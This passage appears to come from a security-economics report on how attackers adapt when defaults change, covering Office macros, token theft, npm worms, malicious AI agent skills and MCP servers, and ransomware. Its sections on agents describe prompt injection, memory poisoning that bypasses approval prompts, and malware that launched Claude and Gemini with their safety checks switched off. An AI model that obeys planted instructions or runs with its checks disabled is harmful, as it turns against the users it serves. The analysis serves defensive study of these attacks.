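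More agents will raise the number of contacts, but better models are making each contacted agent less likely to obey. If the number of contacts doubles while the chance of obeying halves, *R* stays the same. The claim that only density is missing therefore holds best for agents that people run themselves, with default permissions, older open-weight models and no company to update them all. A worm could spread widely among those agents and still fail to take over Maria's agent if a provider hosts it, keeps its model up to date and makes it ask before sending mail.

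## Office macros: how attackers moved when a default changed

For much of the 2010s, criminals infected office computers by emailing a Word or Excel file and persuading the recipient to click a button in it. In 2022 Microsoft changed a default setting, and within about a year attackers had almost stopped using the method. The effect of this change is easier to isolate than either of the two causes that made large worms rare, because the change has an exact date and security companies counted attacks before and after it.

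### How documents came to run programs

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. An accountant might use one to tidy up the same spreadsheet every month. Most Office macros are written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), but Excel also has an older kind known as XL4. Office can run a macro as soon as someone opens the file, so opening a document from a stranger may run code the stranger wrote.

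In 1994, the researcher Joel McNamara built a document that could spread a virus through macros, but kept it secret. According to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022), someone else released a similar virus, Concept, in 1995. McNamara published the earlier work after seeing Concept spread. Concept only displayed an odd message box, but by late 1997 it reportedly accounted for half of all virus infections, and copies had reached CDs issued by Microsoft.

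In 1999, Melissa emailed itself to the first 50 people in each victim's contact list, and the traffic brought networks to a halt at a reported cost of $1.1 billion. Melissa's author earned nothing and went to prison. The adoption lag was about four years if Concept was the first public demonstration and Melissa the first mass malicious use, but close to zero if Concept's own spread counts as malicious.

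Macro viruses declined soon afterwards. According to Check Point Research, this was because criminals had begun to make money from recorded keystrokes and stolen card details, and VBA was badly suited to collecting either. In 2010 Microsoft added Protected View, which showed a yellow warning bar and kept macros from running until the user clicked a button. The decline had begun about ten years earlier, so Protected View can't have started it, although simpler warnings in earlier versions of Office may have contributed to it.

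Macros came back within a few years. By 2012 most people had learned not to run programs that arrived by email, so criminals looked at documents again. They realised that a macro could download and start ordinary malware instead of stealing anything itself. They still had to get past the yellow bar. Some used flaws in Word, but many victims had patched the known ones, and an unknown flaw cost more than a typical campaign could earn.

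Other attackers asked the recipient to click the button. They filled the document with a picture whose text claimed that the button would reveal an invoice or a court summons, and Sophos describes documents with an arrow showing where to click. Tens of thousands of people clicked. When Check Point Research built software to read the text in these pictures, attackers distorted the pictures just enough that the software misread the text but people could still read it.

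Companies could already block macros in files from the internet, but someone had to turn that setting on. Sophos estimates that Microsoft took 20 to 25 years to make it the default. The response lag was 23 years counting from Melissa, though there were few attacks to respond to for about half of that time. It was about ten years counting from the return of macro attacks in the early 2010s, compared with three for the Windows XP firewall.

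### The block and the fall in macro attacks

Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would disable XL4 macros by default, and on 7 February 2022 that it would block VBA macros in files from the internet. Users had been able to run VBA macros in these files with one click. Under the new default, they would see a red bar with a link to an article about the danger. To run a macro, they would have to save the file, open its properties and tick a box to unblock it.

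This comes close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition and researchers observe the result. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Proofpoint counted almost 700 campaigns using VBA macros in 2021, and nearly as many using XL4. A campaign is a set of malicious emails that analysts attribute to one operation. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* gives monthly counts for VBA alone of just under 70 at the start of that period and about 21 at the end.

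By 2023 macros hardly appeared in Proofpoint's data. IBM, which counted emails rather than campaigns, found that 93% fewer emails carried VBA documents in 2023 than the year before, and almost none did after late March.

Much of the fall came before most people had the new setting. Microsoft planned to start the rollout in April 2022, suspended it in early July after users complained, and resumed it later that month. Sherrod DeGrippo, who led threat research at Proofpoint, told Computer Weekly that attackers had begun working on ways around the block when Microsoft announced it. The suspension didn't noticeably bring attackers back to macros, but it was too short to be a good test.

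The timing is also consistent with other causes. Mello (2022), in *Attacks using Office macros decline in wake of Microsoft action*, quotes Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary, who thought attackers had been diversifying for years and that several factors were probably involved. Because the block applied to all internet files, there was no comparable group of users without it. Monthly counts depend heavily on a few large attacker groups. For example, XL4 campaigns jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually busy.

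The behaviour of individual groups is better evidence that the block mattered. Proofpoint tracked 15 groups that used disk images, which are files that Windows opens as if they were separate disks. More than half of these groups started using them after January 2022. At least ten groups began using shortcut files from February 2022, the month of the VBA announcement. So many groups changing within a few months is hard to explain without the announcements, although attackers may have been moving away from macros anyway.

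### What attackers used instead

Microsoft's block relied on the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows software attaches to files from the internet. If an attacker put a document inside a disk image, only the image got the label. Office then treated the document as local, and attackers could again ask the user to enable macros with a click. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the security company Outflank had demonstrated this in 2020. Criminals had little reason to use the technique while macros still worked, and they adopted it about two years later.

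The table shows the main substitutes in the order in which Proofpoint saw them grow.

| Substitute | How it worked | When it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Disk images and archives | Kept the internet label off the file inside | Early 2022 |
| Shortcut files | Ran a command when opened, without a macro | From February 2022 |
| HTML smuggling | Hid an encoded malicious file inside a web page attachment | From June 2022, with peaks in October and the following February |
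| PDF attachments | Served as a new first step towards installing malware | From December 2022 |
| OneNote files | Hid a program behind a picture of a button | December 2022 to January 2023 |

Proofpoint reports that campaigns with shortcut files rose by 1,675%. Computer Weekly gives fewer than ten such campaigns in October 2021 and just over 70 in June 2022. A rise from 4 to 71 is exactly 1,675% and fits Computer Weekly's counts. The percentage is so high because the starting count was so low. With eight campaigns in October instead of four, the same June count would have given a rise of less than 800%. By June, shortcuts were only about as common as VBA macros had been in October.

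OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, shows how fast a substitute could spread. Proofpoint saw six campaigns using it in December 2022, all delivering the same malware, and more than 50 in January 2023, delivering eight kinds. On 31 January, a prominent group that Proofpoint calls TA577, which sells access to infected computers, also began using OneNote. The victim still had to double-click a fake button and then accept a warning. Attackers were again getting people to click past a warning, as they had before 2022, but now in a program where people didn't yet expect it. SecurityWeek reports that attackers could still embed files in OneNote documents after a partial fix.

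Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes one group adopting a technique and several others following within weeks or months. This is much faster than the roughly 800 days that new exploits took to overtake old ones in Symantec's records. The work-averse model allows for both speeds, since an attacker whose old method is about to stop making money has much more reason to switch. However, Proofpoint (2023) found that Emotet's operators, who sent more than 25 million messages in 2022, were slow to adapt.

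Predicting that attackers would move away from macros was easier than predicting what they would use instead. Proofpoint's researchers expected the move, and at first thought Excel add-in files might replace macros. Use of those files rose only slightly. No single technique took over, and some groups were still changing methods years later. In the second half of 2025, Proofpoint saw a group called TA584 adopt ClickFix, a trick that doesn't need a malicious attachment. A fake error message or similar page persuades people to paste a malicious command into their own computer and run it.

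### Multi-factor login and stolen sessions

Passwords went through the same change more slowly. Multi-factor login asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is no longer enough. But after login, the service gives the user's browser or app an access token so the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. Anyone who steals the token may be able to use the account without the password or the code.

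Attackers get tokens in several ways. Malware can copy them from an infected computer, and Microsoft (2026) describes ClickFix campaigns that install such malware. In an adversary-in-the-middle attack, a fake site passes the victim's login details to the real one and keeps the token that comes back. Device code phishing misuses a login method meant for televisions and other devices that are awkward to type on. The attacker starts a login and sends the victim the code. When the victim enters it on Microsoft's real site and completes the second check, the attacker is logged in.

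Microsoft traced one device code campaign against governments, charities and companies back to August 2024. It had moderate confidence that the group behind the campaign served Russian interests. By February 2026 criminals were using EvilTokens, a kit for the same attack that WeLiveSecurity found on sale through Telegram. In about 18 months, the method had gone from a campaign against chosen organisations to a commercial service. A device code normally expires after 15 minutes, but Microsoft found attackers generating codes automatically so that victims received fresh ones. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) called EvilTokens one of the top phishing services in September, when the company and its partners disrupted it.

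Other token thefts have continued on a large scale. The Hacker News' *Mirage2FA Surge Hits 4,500 US and EU Companies* (2026) reported more than 9,000 potential session thefts with another kit, though some of those attempts may have failed. In October, The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026) described a smaller campaign with confirmed victims, in which the attackers also registered 48 devices of their own.

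Guessing passwords remains by far the most common attack on accounts. Microsoft (2025) found that more than 97% of identity attacks between April and June 2025 were attempts to guess passwords. Token theft by malware made up 2.4%, and adversary-in-the-middle attacks 0.24%. These are shares of attempts, and making millions of guesses can take a criminal less effort than building one good fake login page. Token theft could therefore account for a much larger share of successful break-ins than of attempts.

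Password guessing also continues because many accounts are still open to it. Only 41% of Microsoft's business customers used multi-factor login in 2024, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*, so an attacker could skip the protected accounts and try the rest. Macro attackers had fewer easy targets once Microsoft changed the setting for everyone, and they abandoned macros much more completely.

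### Whether total harm fell

A defence can be worth having even if every attacker finds a substitute. If attackers launch 30% more attacks but each is 40% less likely to succeed, and the damage per success stays the same, total harm changes by a factor of

1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78.

It falls by 22% even though defenders see more attacks.

For macros, we have counts of attacks but not of successes. Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report* says that detections of known malware files in email fell by 32% in 2022, to about 506,000, and attributes the fall to Microsoft's block. Detections of unknown malware rose from 2.5 million to 3.7 million. Together, detections rose by about 30%, so if these figures represented all attacks, the average attack would have had to be at least 23% less successful for total harm to fall. But the figures count only files that Trend Micro caught, and the harm came from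 the ones that reached people and worked. Better detection would also have raised the count.

Check Point Research hoped that the extra work of getting around the macro block would drive some small criminals out of business. It gave the example of a Nigerian spammer who resented paying for every tool and might not pay for a bypass as well. That is plausible for criminals who were barely making money. However, the disk image trick was public and easy to copy, and nobody seems to have counted how many criminals gave up.

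The evidence for multi-factor login is better. Microsoft (2025) estimates that it still reduces the risk of a compromised account by more than 99%, even as token theft grows. Microsoft sells these protections, and customers who use them may be more careful in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller, but it would have to be far smaller for displacement to cancel it out. To steal a token, an attacker must infect a computer or keep a victim interacting with a fake site in real time, which is more work than trying a list of common passwords.

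Shutting down a phishing service probably has a less lasting effect than changing a default. Police and companies disrupted the Tycoon2FA service in early March 2026. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that messages linked to it fell by 15% that month after rising 44% in February, which still left them about 22% above January's level. But almost a third of March's messages arrived within three days early in the month, and many later ones led to pages that no longer worked. Some of Tycoon2FA's customers may have moved to Mirage2FA and EvilTokens, which were both active later in the year, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

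### Approval prompts and default permissions

Like the yellow bar in Word, an agent's request for approval stops a risky action until a person clicks, and it depends on that person noticing that something is wrong. The macro attackers had to draw a picture explaining why the recipient should click. A hijacked agent could write the explanation itself, in the same friendly style it uses when it asks Maria to let it send an ordinary reply. It could also wait to ask until she had approved a dozen harmless requests.

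Maria might not read a request carefully even without such an explanation. Claude Code users approve nearly every request, which doesn't prove that they click without reading, because most requests are presumably fine. But most of Anthropic's paid testers missed a clearly dangerous command. Microsoft (2026) reports that its own attack testers saw approval prompts ignored, and sometimes bypassed by a false policy planted in an agent's memory. A more attentive user wouldn't have prevented the bypasses.

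Sandboxes and restricted permissions are closer to the 2022 block, because they limit what the agent can do whatever the user clicks. Like macro blocking before 2022, these limits are often optional. OpenClaw's users have to turn on its sandbox, and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is also optional. Claude Code's automated check, now the default on most plans, falls somewhere in between. It caught far more than the paid testers did, but an attacker can look for actions it allows, much as attackers looked for pictures that Check Point Research's software couldn't read.

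The disk image trick suggests where stricter defaults for agents could fail. The block worked only while a document kept its internet label, and attackers removed the label by putting the document in a disk image. Agents can lose track of where text came from in a similar way, as they did in the few attacks that got past CaMeL. Saving text to memory may also remove the record of its source. Microsoft's testers found that an attacker who can put text where an agent reads it can often get it into the agent's memory, most commonly by email. If Maria's agent saved a stranger's instruction as a note and read it a week later, the note might look like one of her own preferences.

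Attackers could also avoid the agent's defences by stealing its access tokens. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that the data collected by password-stealing malware now includes session tokens and keys for AI services. A thief who took over Maria's session might be able to give her agent orders directly and press the approval button too. A thief with the token that connects the agent to her mailbox could get into the mailbox without using the agent. Microsoft (2026) reports that identity and credential abuse made up 10% of the attack activity it observed against AI systems on its Azure cloud, and abuse of tools and agents made up 12%.

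Better protection for people's accounts may push attackers towards agents. Microsoft (2025) says that as people's logins become more secure, attackers are turning to the accounts used by apps and scripts, which often have broad permissions and weaker controls. Microsoft (2026) now includes agents among the identities that companies need to protect. This displacement could begin before anyone has made much money from prompt injection.

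If the main providers made strict limits the default, mass attackers already profiting from agents would probably begin moving to other techniques within months, perhaps as soon as the change was announced. Researchers have published plenty of techniques for them to try, as Outflank had before the macro block. Providers may find it harder to keep the limits on than to introduce them. Microsoft suspended its block after complaints, even though hardly anyone needed to run macros in documents from strangers. Many people want their agents to read outside text and act on it, so providers will probably face more pressure to loosen such a default than Microsoft did.

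## Software packages: attacks through components that users trust

Developers install software packages on purpose, and the code often starts automatically, so an attacker who poisons a package doesn't have to get a stranger to open a file and click a button, as macro attackers did. Large attacks of this kind came two to nine years after the first well-known demonstration, depending on what counts as large, while malicious add-ons for AI agents came much sooner.

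### How one package reaches many people

A package is code that programmers share so that others don't have to write it again, and a registry is a public collection of packages. Most of the attacks below used npm, the main registry for the JavaScript language.

Suppose a developer types one command to install a calendar package for a website. The npm software also downloads every package that the calendar needs, and every package that those need. There can be dozens of these packages, mostly written by people the developer has never heard of, and any of them may include a script that runs during installation. If an attacker takes over one author's account and publishes a malicious version, the attacker's code can run on every computer that installs it.

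Developers' computers are also good places to steal from. They often hold access tokens for cloud servers, private code and the registry itself.

### From misspelled names to worms

*Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016) describes an experiment that Nikolai Tschacher, a student in Hamburg, reported in June 2016. To find out what happens when developers mistype a package's name, he uploaded packages to npm and the Python and Ruby registries under names very similar to those of 214 popular packages (Help Net Security, *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*). More than 17,000 computers ran his code, and about half of the installations gave it administrator rights. Tschacher also explained how such an attack could become a worm by using the command histories on victims' computers.

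In 2018 an attacker gained control of a popular package, event-stream, by becoming its maintainer. The package averaged about two million downloads a week, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* by Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues. The attacker added a dependency with hidden code that stole from users of a bitcoin wallet called Copay. Nobody noticed for two and a half months, and Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) counts 8 million downloads in that time. The code had nothing to steal on nearly all of those machines, but the attacker wanted only a small group of victims and reached them without having to find them first. Herley thought that having to find victims made many targeted attacks unprofitable.

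Alex Birsan found another route, called dependency confusion, in February 2021. Companies often write packages for their own use and keep them in a private store. As Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains, an attacker who learned the name of such a package could publish one with the same name and a higher version number on the public registry, and the company's computers might install that one instead. Birsan used this method to run code inside 35 large companies, including Microsoft and Apple, and earned $130,000 in rewards for reporting it, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021).

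Shai-Hulud, the worm that Tschacher had warned about, arrived nine years after his experiment. The security company Socket disclosed it on 15 September 2025. The worm searched each infected computer for credentials and used them to publish malicious versions of the victim's own packages, whose users became the next victims. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported more than 500 compromised packages. One stolen token can give access to every package its owner publishes, and each package may have thousands of users, so such a worm can easily pass the spread threshold.

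More attacks followed in 2026. In May, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, according to Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm*. In July, Microsoft (2026) found a coordinated compromise of the AsyncAPI project's packages. The largest case, ChainDrop, began on 4 August when attackers took over the account of a maintainer whose storage library, keyv, had about 127 million downloads a week.

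According to Microsoft, ChainDrop spread by using a stolen publishing token. It downloaded the latest release of each package the victim controlled, inserted itself, raised the version number slightly and published the result, which looked like a routine update to other developers.

Published counts of the outbreak's size differ. The company StepSecurity counted 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions, according to btw.media. The company Aikido counted at least 868 packages but only about 1,380 versions, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*. The two companies must also have used different counting methods, because a later count would have been higher on both measures. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) adds up the packages' usual downloads, which shows how popular they were before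 the attack. Far fewer people will have installed a poisoned version.

### Causes and lags

Package registries made the attack possible by making free code easy to reuse. *Defending Against Package Typosquatting* (Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020) points out that importing a stranger's package is trivial and publishing one is easy. Automatic installation also helped attackers, because few people read dozens of packages before running them.

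Attackers may have turned to software packages partly because direct targets became harder to attack, but the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The event-stream attack came more than three years before Microsoft announced that it would block macros, and Shai-Hulud came more than three years after, whereas attackers who relied on macros had switched to other methods within months. Better login security is a more plausible cause. ChainDrop checked whether each stolen npm token could publish without a second proof of identity, which suggests that the attackers wanted a way around multi-factor login.

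The adoption lag, counted from June 2016, was about two years and three months if event-stream was the first mass malicious use. If that attack was too narrowly aimed to count and Shai-Hulud was the first, the lag was nine years and three months. The best figure is probably in between, because criminals published many smaller malicious packages in the meantime.

The response lag continued in August 2026, nearly eight years after event-stream and eleven months after Shai-Hulud, when ChainDrop could still run automatically on installation.

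### Skills, plug-ins and Model Context Protocol servers

People extend AI agents much as developers extend programs. A skill is a folder of written instructions for the model, often with small programs for it to run. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that gives an agent tools, such as one for sending email. A plug-in can bundle several such additions into one installation.

*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that skills run on the user's own computer with the user's permissions, while an MCP server's code runs on a separately administered server. This distinction doesn't always hold in practice, because people also download MCP servers from npm and run them locally.

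A malicious skill can attack through its programs and through its written instructions. If Maria installs a skill for sorting invoices, its programs can read whatever her own programs can read, and its instructions enter the model's context as something she chose to add. Developers can train a model to ignore orders in a stranger's email, but a skill works only if the model follows its instructions, so progress against indirect prompt injection may protect Maria less well against malicious skills.

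Coding agents also install ordinary packages themselves. Models sometimes invent package names that sound right, and an attacker who guesses such a name can register it.

### The Nx compromise

Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about 6 million installs a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is the project's own account of the attack on 26 August 2025. Nx automatically checked the title of every proposed change to its code by pasting it into a command, which is the same mistake that makes SQL injection possible. An attacker proposed a change with commands in its title.

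The commands gave the attacker a token, which had broad permissions because Nx still used an old GitHub setting. GitHub had made narrower permissions the default in February 2023, but only for new projects. The attacker used the token to steal a second one, for publishing on npm, and released poisoned versions that stayed available for four hours.

These versions searched the victim's computer for secrets and posted them publicly on GitHub. They also tried to get the victim's AI tools, including Claude and Gemini, to help. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the malware started the tools with options that switched off their safety checks. The security company GitGuardian found 2,349 different secrets and up to 1,346 places where the malware had posted data.

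At 6 million installs a week, there would be about 143,000 in four hours, and 1,346 is roughly 1% of that. Many installations presumably used older versions, the malware didn't work on Windows, and GitHub was already taking the leaked data offline. ChainDrop's two billion monthly installs would similarly overstate the attack's reach.

The malware was already running with the victim's permissions, so the AI tools gave the attacker no extra access and could only help with the search. Even so, this was an early criminal attempt to use many people's own agents against them at once.

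### The first malicious MCP server

Postmark is a company that sends email for businesses. In September 2025 someone published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let an agent send mail through Postmark. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package. The first 15 versions were clean, but the sixteenth secretly sent the attacker a copy of every email.

The security company Koi discovered the change and called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Koi also wrote that a tool like this can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, but this attacker spent only two days building trust. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September.

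Koi's estimate of the harm is also shaky. It took 1,500 weekly downloads, guessed that 20% were in active use, counted each of those as a separate organisation, and guessed how many emails each one sent. That gave 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi sells protection against such packages, so it has an interest in a high estimate. The theft itself is not in doubt, but the real number of victims could be far smaller.

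The attack did not need prompt injection. If Maria's agent had used this tool, it would have drafted an honest reply, she could have read and approved every word, and the tool would then have added the extra recipient. Approval prompts protect her only if the software that shows her the message also sends it.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, the open-source agent described earlier. On 2 February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that it had detected hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days. They mostly delivered familiar kinds of malware, such as programs that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control.

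Two surveys found very different rates of malicious skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) examined 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, or about 2%. At least eight of the malicious skills were still on ClawHub. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two other sites in January 2026 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%.

The gap has several likely causes. Liu and colleagues collected their skills before the February wave, and the sites they used list skills from all over GitHub, including many that probably have few users. Their method was also strict. They searched for suspicious patterns, ran the 4,287 matches in isolation for up to a minute at a time, and had two researchers review the results. They could have missed a skill that waited longer before attacking. For someone who installs popular OpenClaw skills, the higher figure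 is probably the better guide, especially since ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* says that some of ClawHub's most downloaded skills were malware.

In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more cases of malicious skills, two of which stole data from Macs. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who copied existing skills and added malicious code later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, a count that includes repeat and automated downloads.

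ThreatDown warns that a malicious skill can write instructions into the agent's memory file, where they remain after the skill is removed. ChainDrop similarly targeted developers by planting files in the settings that Claude and a popular code editor read when someone opens a project.

### The Drift token theft

The incident that may have affected the most organisations involved Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for talking to potential customers. Companies connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. According to Google, a group used Drift's access tokens, rather than a poisoned package, to steal large amounts of data from those records between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

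SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) notes that the attackers didn't exploit a flaw in Salesforce and were looking for keys to other cloud services. They also didn't have to fool a language model, so the same theft would have worked against a calendar app with the same permissions. It resembles the theft of sessions from human users, except that one supplier's tokens gave access to the records of hundreds of companies. As agents connect to more services, their suppliers will hold more such tokens, and attackers may find it easier to steal from the supplier than to hijack each customer's agent.

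### How much shorter the agent lags were

For agents, the adoption lags in the table start at the launch of each kind of add-on. Nobody can demonstrate an attack on a product before it exists, so the true lags can only be shorter.

| Route | Start | Malicious use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages, narrow target | June 2016 | event-stream, September 2018 | 2 years 3 months |
| Packages, anyone who installs | June 2016 | Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | 9 years 3 months |
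| MCP servers | November 2024 | postmark-mcp, September 2025 | 10 months |
| Skills | October 2025 | ClawHub, February 2026 | 4 months |

MCP servers took a little over a third as long as event-stream, and skills took about a seventh as long. Skills took about one twenty-eighth as long as Shai-Hulud. That last ratio makes the argument that everything has sped up look stronger than it is, because nobody has counted the victims of the ClawHub skills, and one fake email tool falls well short of mass use.

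The lags for agents also look short because security companies now watch new marketplaces from the start, as Koi and VirusTotal did. Fewer companies watched npm in its early years, so malicious packages there could have gone unreported for longer.

Still, the difference is too large to be explained only by who was looking. Criminals probably already knew how to do this, which explains the difference better than something about AI would. Password-stealing programs and stolen tokens are old methods. In the data from Liu and colleagues, a single actor who imitated well-known brands was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills, and *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) describes official-looking names on ClawHub that didn't belong to OpenClaw. Tschacher had tested much the same trick in 2016. If skills are only a new place for his technique, its adoption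 lag ended years ago, and the four months measure how long criminals took to start using it in skills.

Indirect prompt injection is a useful comparison because it targets the same agents in the same years. It is specific to language models, and criminals had no practice with it. Its adoption lag had reached nearly four years and was still growing. If AI itself made attackers adopt every method faster, indirect prompt injection should have spread quickly too.

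AI mattered in other ways. The two sites that Liu and colleagues studied listed more than 98,000 skills within three months of the launch, which gave criminals a large market almost at once. Some malicious skills also used written instructions to change what the agent did, which has no counterpart in an ordinary package. These were reasons to attack agents, but attackers already had most of the techniques they needed.

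The next marketplace for agent add-ons will therefore probably attract malicious add-ons within months of becoming popular. These short lags are weak evidence of how soon criminals will profit from methods they haven't used before.

### Signing, scanning and delayed installation

Registries have three main defences, the first of which is signing. npm can attach a signed record, called provenance, that shows which project and build system a package came from. The poisoned Nx packages had no provenance, which helped the Nx team recognise them, but users were still at risk because npm also installs unsigned packages. Valid provenance doesn't rule out an attack either. ChainDrop's first poisoned releases had it because the attackers had taken over the maintainer's account and used the project's normal release system.

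After the attack, Nx stopped using long-lived publishing tokens and now requires a person to approve each release with a second proof of identity. The approval is probably the more important change, because Microsoft found that ChainDrop could also publish through some projects' automated systems without a stored npm token.

Scanning is the defence that agent marketplaces have most clearly adopted. In January 2026 the two sites in the study by Liu and colleagues vetted nothing. Later that year OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal to scan skills on ClawHub. Another marketplace, skills.sh, displays the results of security audits.

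Scanners still miss a lot. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR got a harmless test skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. In November, *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) described a malicious skill that was still on skills.sh with three passed audits. AIR had found the same malware in 487 public code projects, although 413 were copies of others. Even npm, which has much more experience, can miss known malware. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a version of the Shai-Hulud worm that researchers had already documented appeared in four npm releases in September.

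Stricter scanning can also block harmless skills. Of the 4,287 skills that Liu and colleagues flagged for suspicious patterns, fewer than 4% turned out to be malicious, so a marketplace that blocked every match would remove about 26 harmless skills for each malicious one. Reporting confirmed cases worked better, and 93.6% of the malicious skills were gone within 30 days. But a malicious skill can steal passwords in seconds, so it can still do harm before it is removed.

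The third defence is to wait before installing new versions. npm has an option that refuses any version younger than a chosen age, which Microsoft recommended after ChainDrop. The option also covers MCP servers installed through npm. A one-day delay would have kept out the malicious Nx versions, which stayed up for four hours. A week might not have been enough for postmark-mcp, which turned malicious two weeks before ThaiCERT's notice, and no practical delay would have stopped the event-stream attack.

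Waiting to install new versions works only if somebody inspects them in the meantime. It also delays security fixes, which matters more now that attackers often exploit new flaws within a week. Skills that change after installation need the same treatment, because a scan of the first version can't detect malicious code added later.

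## Ransomware: how a new way to be paid changed the attacks

A thief who steals passwords through a malicious package still has to turn them into money. A criminal who uses ransomware is paid directly by the victim, by locking the victim's files, usually with encryption, and selling them the key. The idea was public by 1989, but ransomware became a big business only after 2013, when criminals began to collect ransoms in bitcoin.

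### From floppy disks to bitcoin

In December 1989 the biologist Joseph Popp mailed thousands of floppy disks that offered information about AIDS. After 90 restarts, the program on the disk encrypted the computer's file names and demanded a licence fee. The scheme was hard to profit from. Popp had to pay for every disk and stamp, and victims had to send money to a post office box in Panama, which gave the police a location to investigate. The program also contained its own key, so experts could extract it and restore the file names without paying the fee.

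Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, showed how an attacker could keep victims from finding the key to their files. They used public-key encryption, in which one key locks data and a different key unlocks it. The malicious program carries only the locking key. On each computer it generates a random key, encrypts the files with it, locks that random key with the locking key and erases the unlocked copy. The victim sends the locked random key with the payment, and the attacker unlocks it and sends it back. One victim's random key won't decrypt another's files, because each computer has its own. Studying the program doesn't reveal the unlocking key, but victims who have a backup can restore their files without it.

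Young and Yung also suggested that attackers could demand electronic money. In their 2017 essay, also called *Cryptovirology*, they recalled critics insisting that no victim would ever pay.

Criminals tried ransomware before bitcoin existed. In 2005 a program called GPCode encrypted people's documents and asked for $100 to $200 through e-gold, an online payment service. But a single company ran e-gold, and the authorities could demand its records. CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, combined sound public-key encryption with payment in bitcoin, which no company controls and no bank can reverse. Criminals earned more because victims could no longer recover their files without paying, and collecting the money became less risky.

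This timing suggests an economic cause. Bitcoin probably explains how large ransomware became better than why it started, since bitcoin had existed since January 2009 and CryptoLocker also accepted prepaid vouchers. A voucher held a few hundred dollars at most, which might be enough to ransom a family's photos but was too little for a company's servers. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), a study by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, reports a median payment of $155,257 in 2024, and 97% of reported payments over the three years were in bitcoin.

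The adoption lag to CryptoLocker was almost 24 years from Popp's disks, about 17 from Young and Yung's paper, and less than five from the launch of bitcoin. The response lag had passed 13 years by December 2026 and was still growing. Backups are the main remedy, but each organisation has to set them up and test them. Since 2017, Windows has had a setting that stops unfamiliar programs from changing protected folders, but it is off by default.

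### Rented tools and stolen data

Some developers then began renting their ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, usually for a share of the ransom. An affiliate could start without knowing how to write encryption software, and the developer could earn from far more victims than one group could attack. Access brokers specialize in breaking into company networks and selling the access. A gang can now be very small. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) reports that leaked chats from The Gentlemen, one of the three largest operations, showed a core team of about nine people.

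The average price of access has also fallen, from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures quoted in Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, while ransomware gangs received 58 times as much. That ratio overstates the return on buying access, since gangs have other costs and many break in without a broker.

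From late 2019 a gang called Maze, followed by many others, copied victims' files before locking them and threatened to publish the copies. A company with good backups might still pay to keep its files private, so the gangs made money from victims who would otherwise have refused. In one campaign in early 2021, the CL0P gang stole files without locking them. Coveware, which negotiates with gangs on behalf of victims, says in *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) that this worked well at the time because victims weren't confident they could tell what had been taken.

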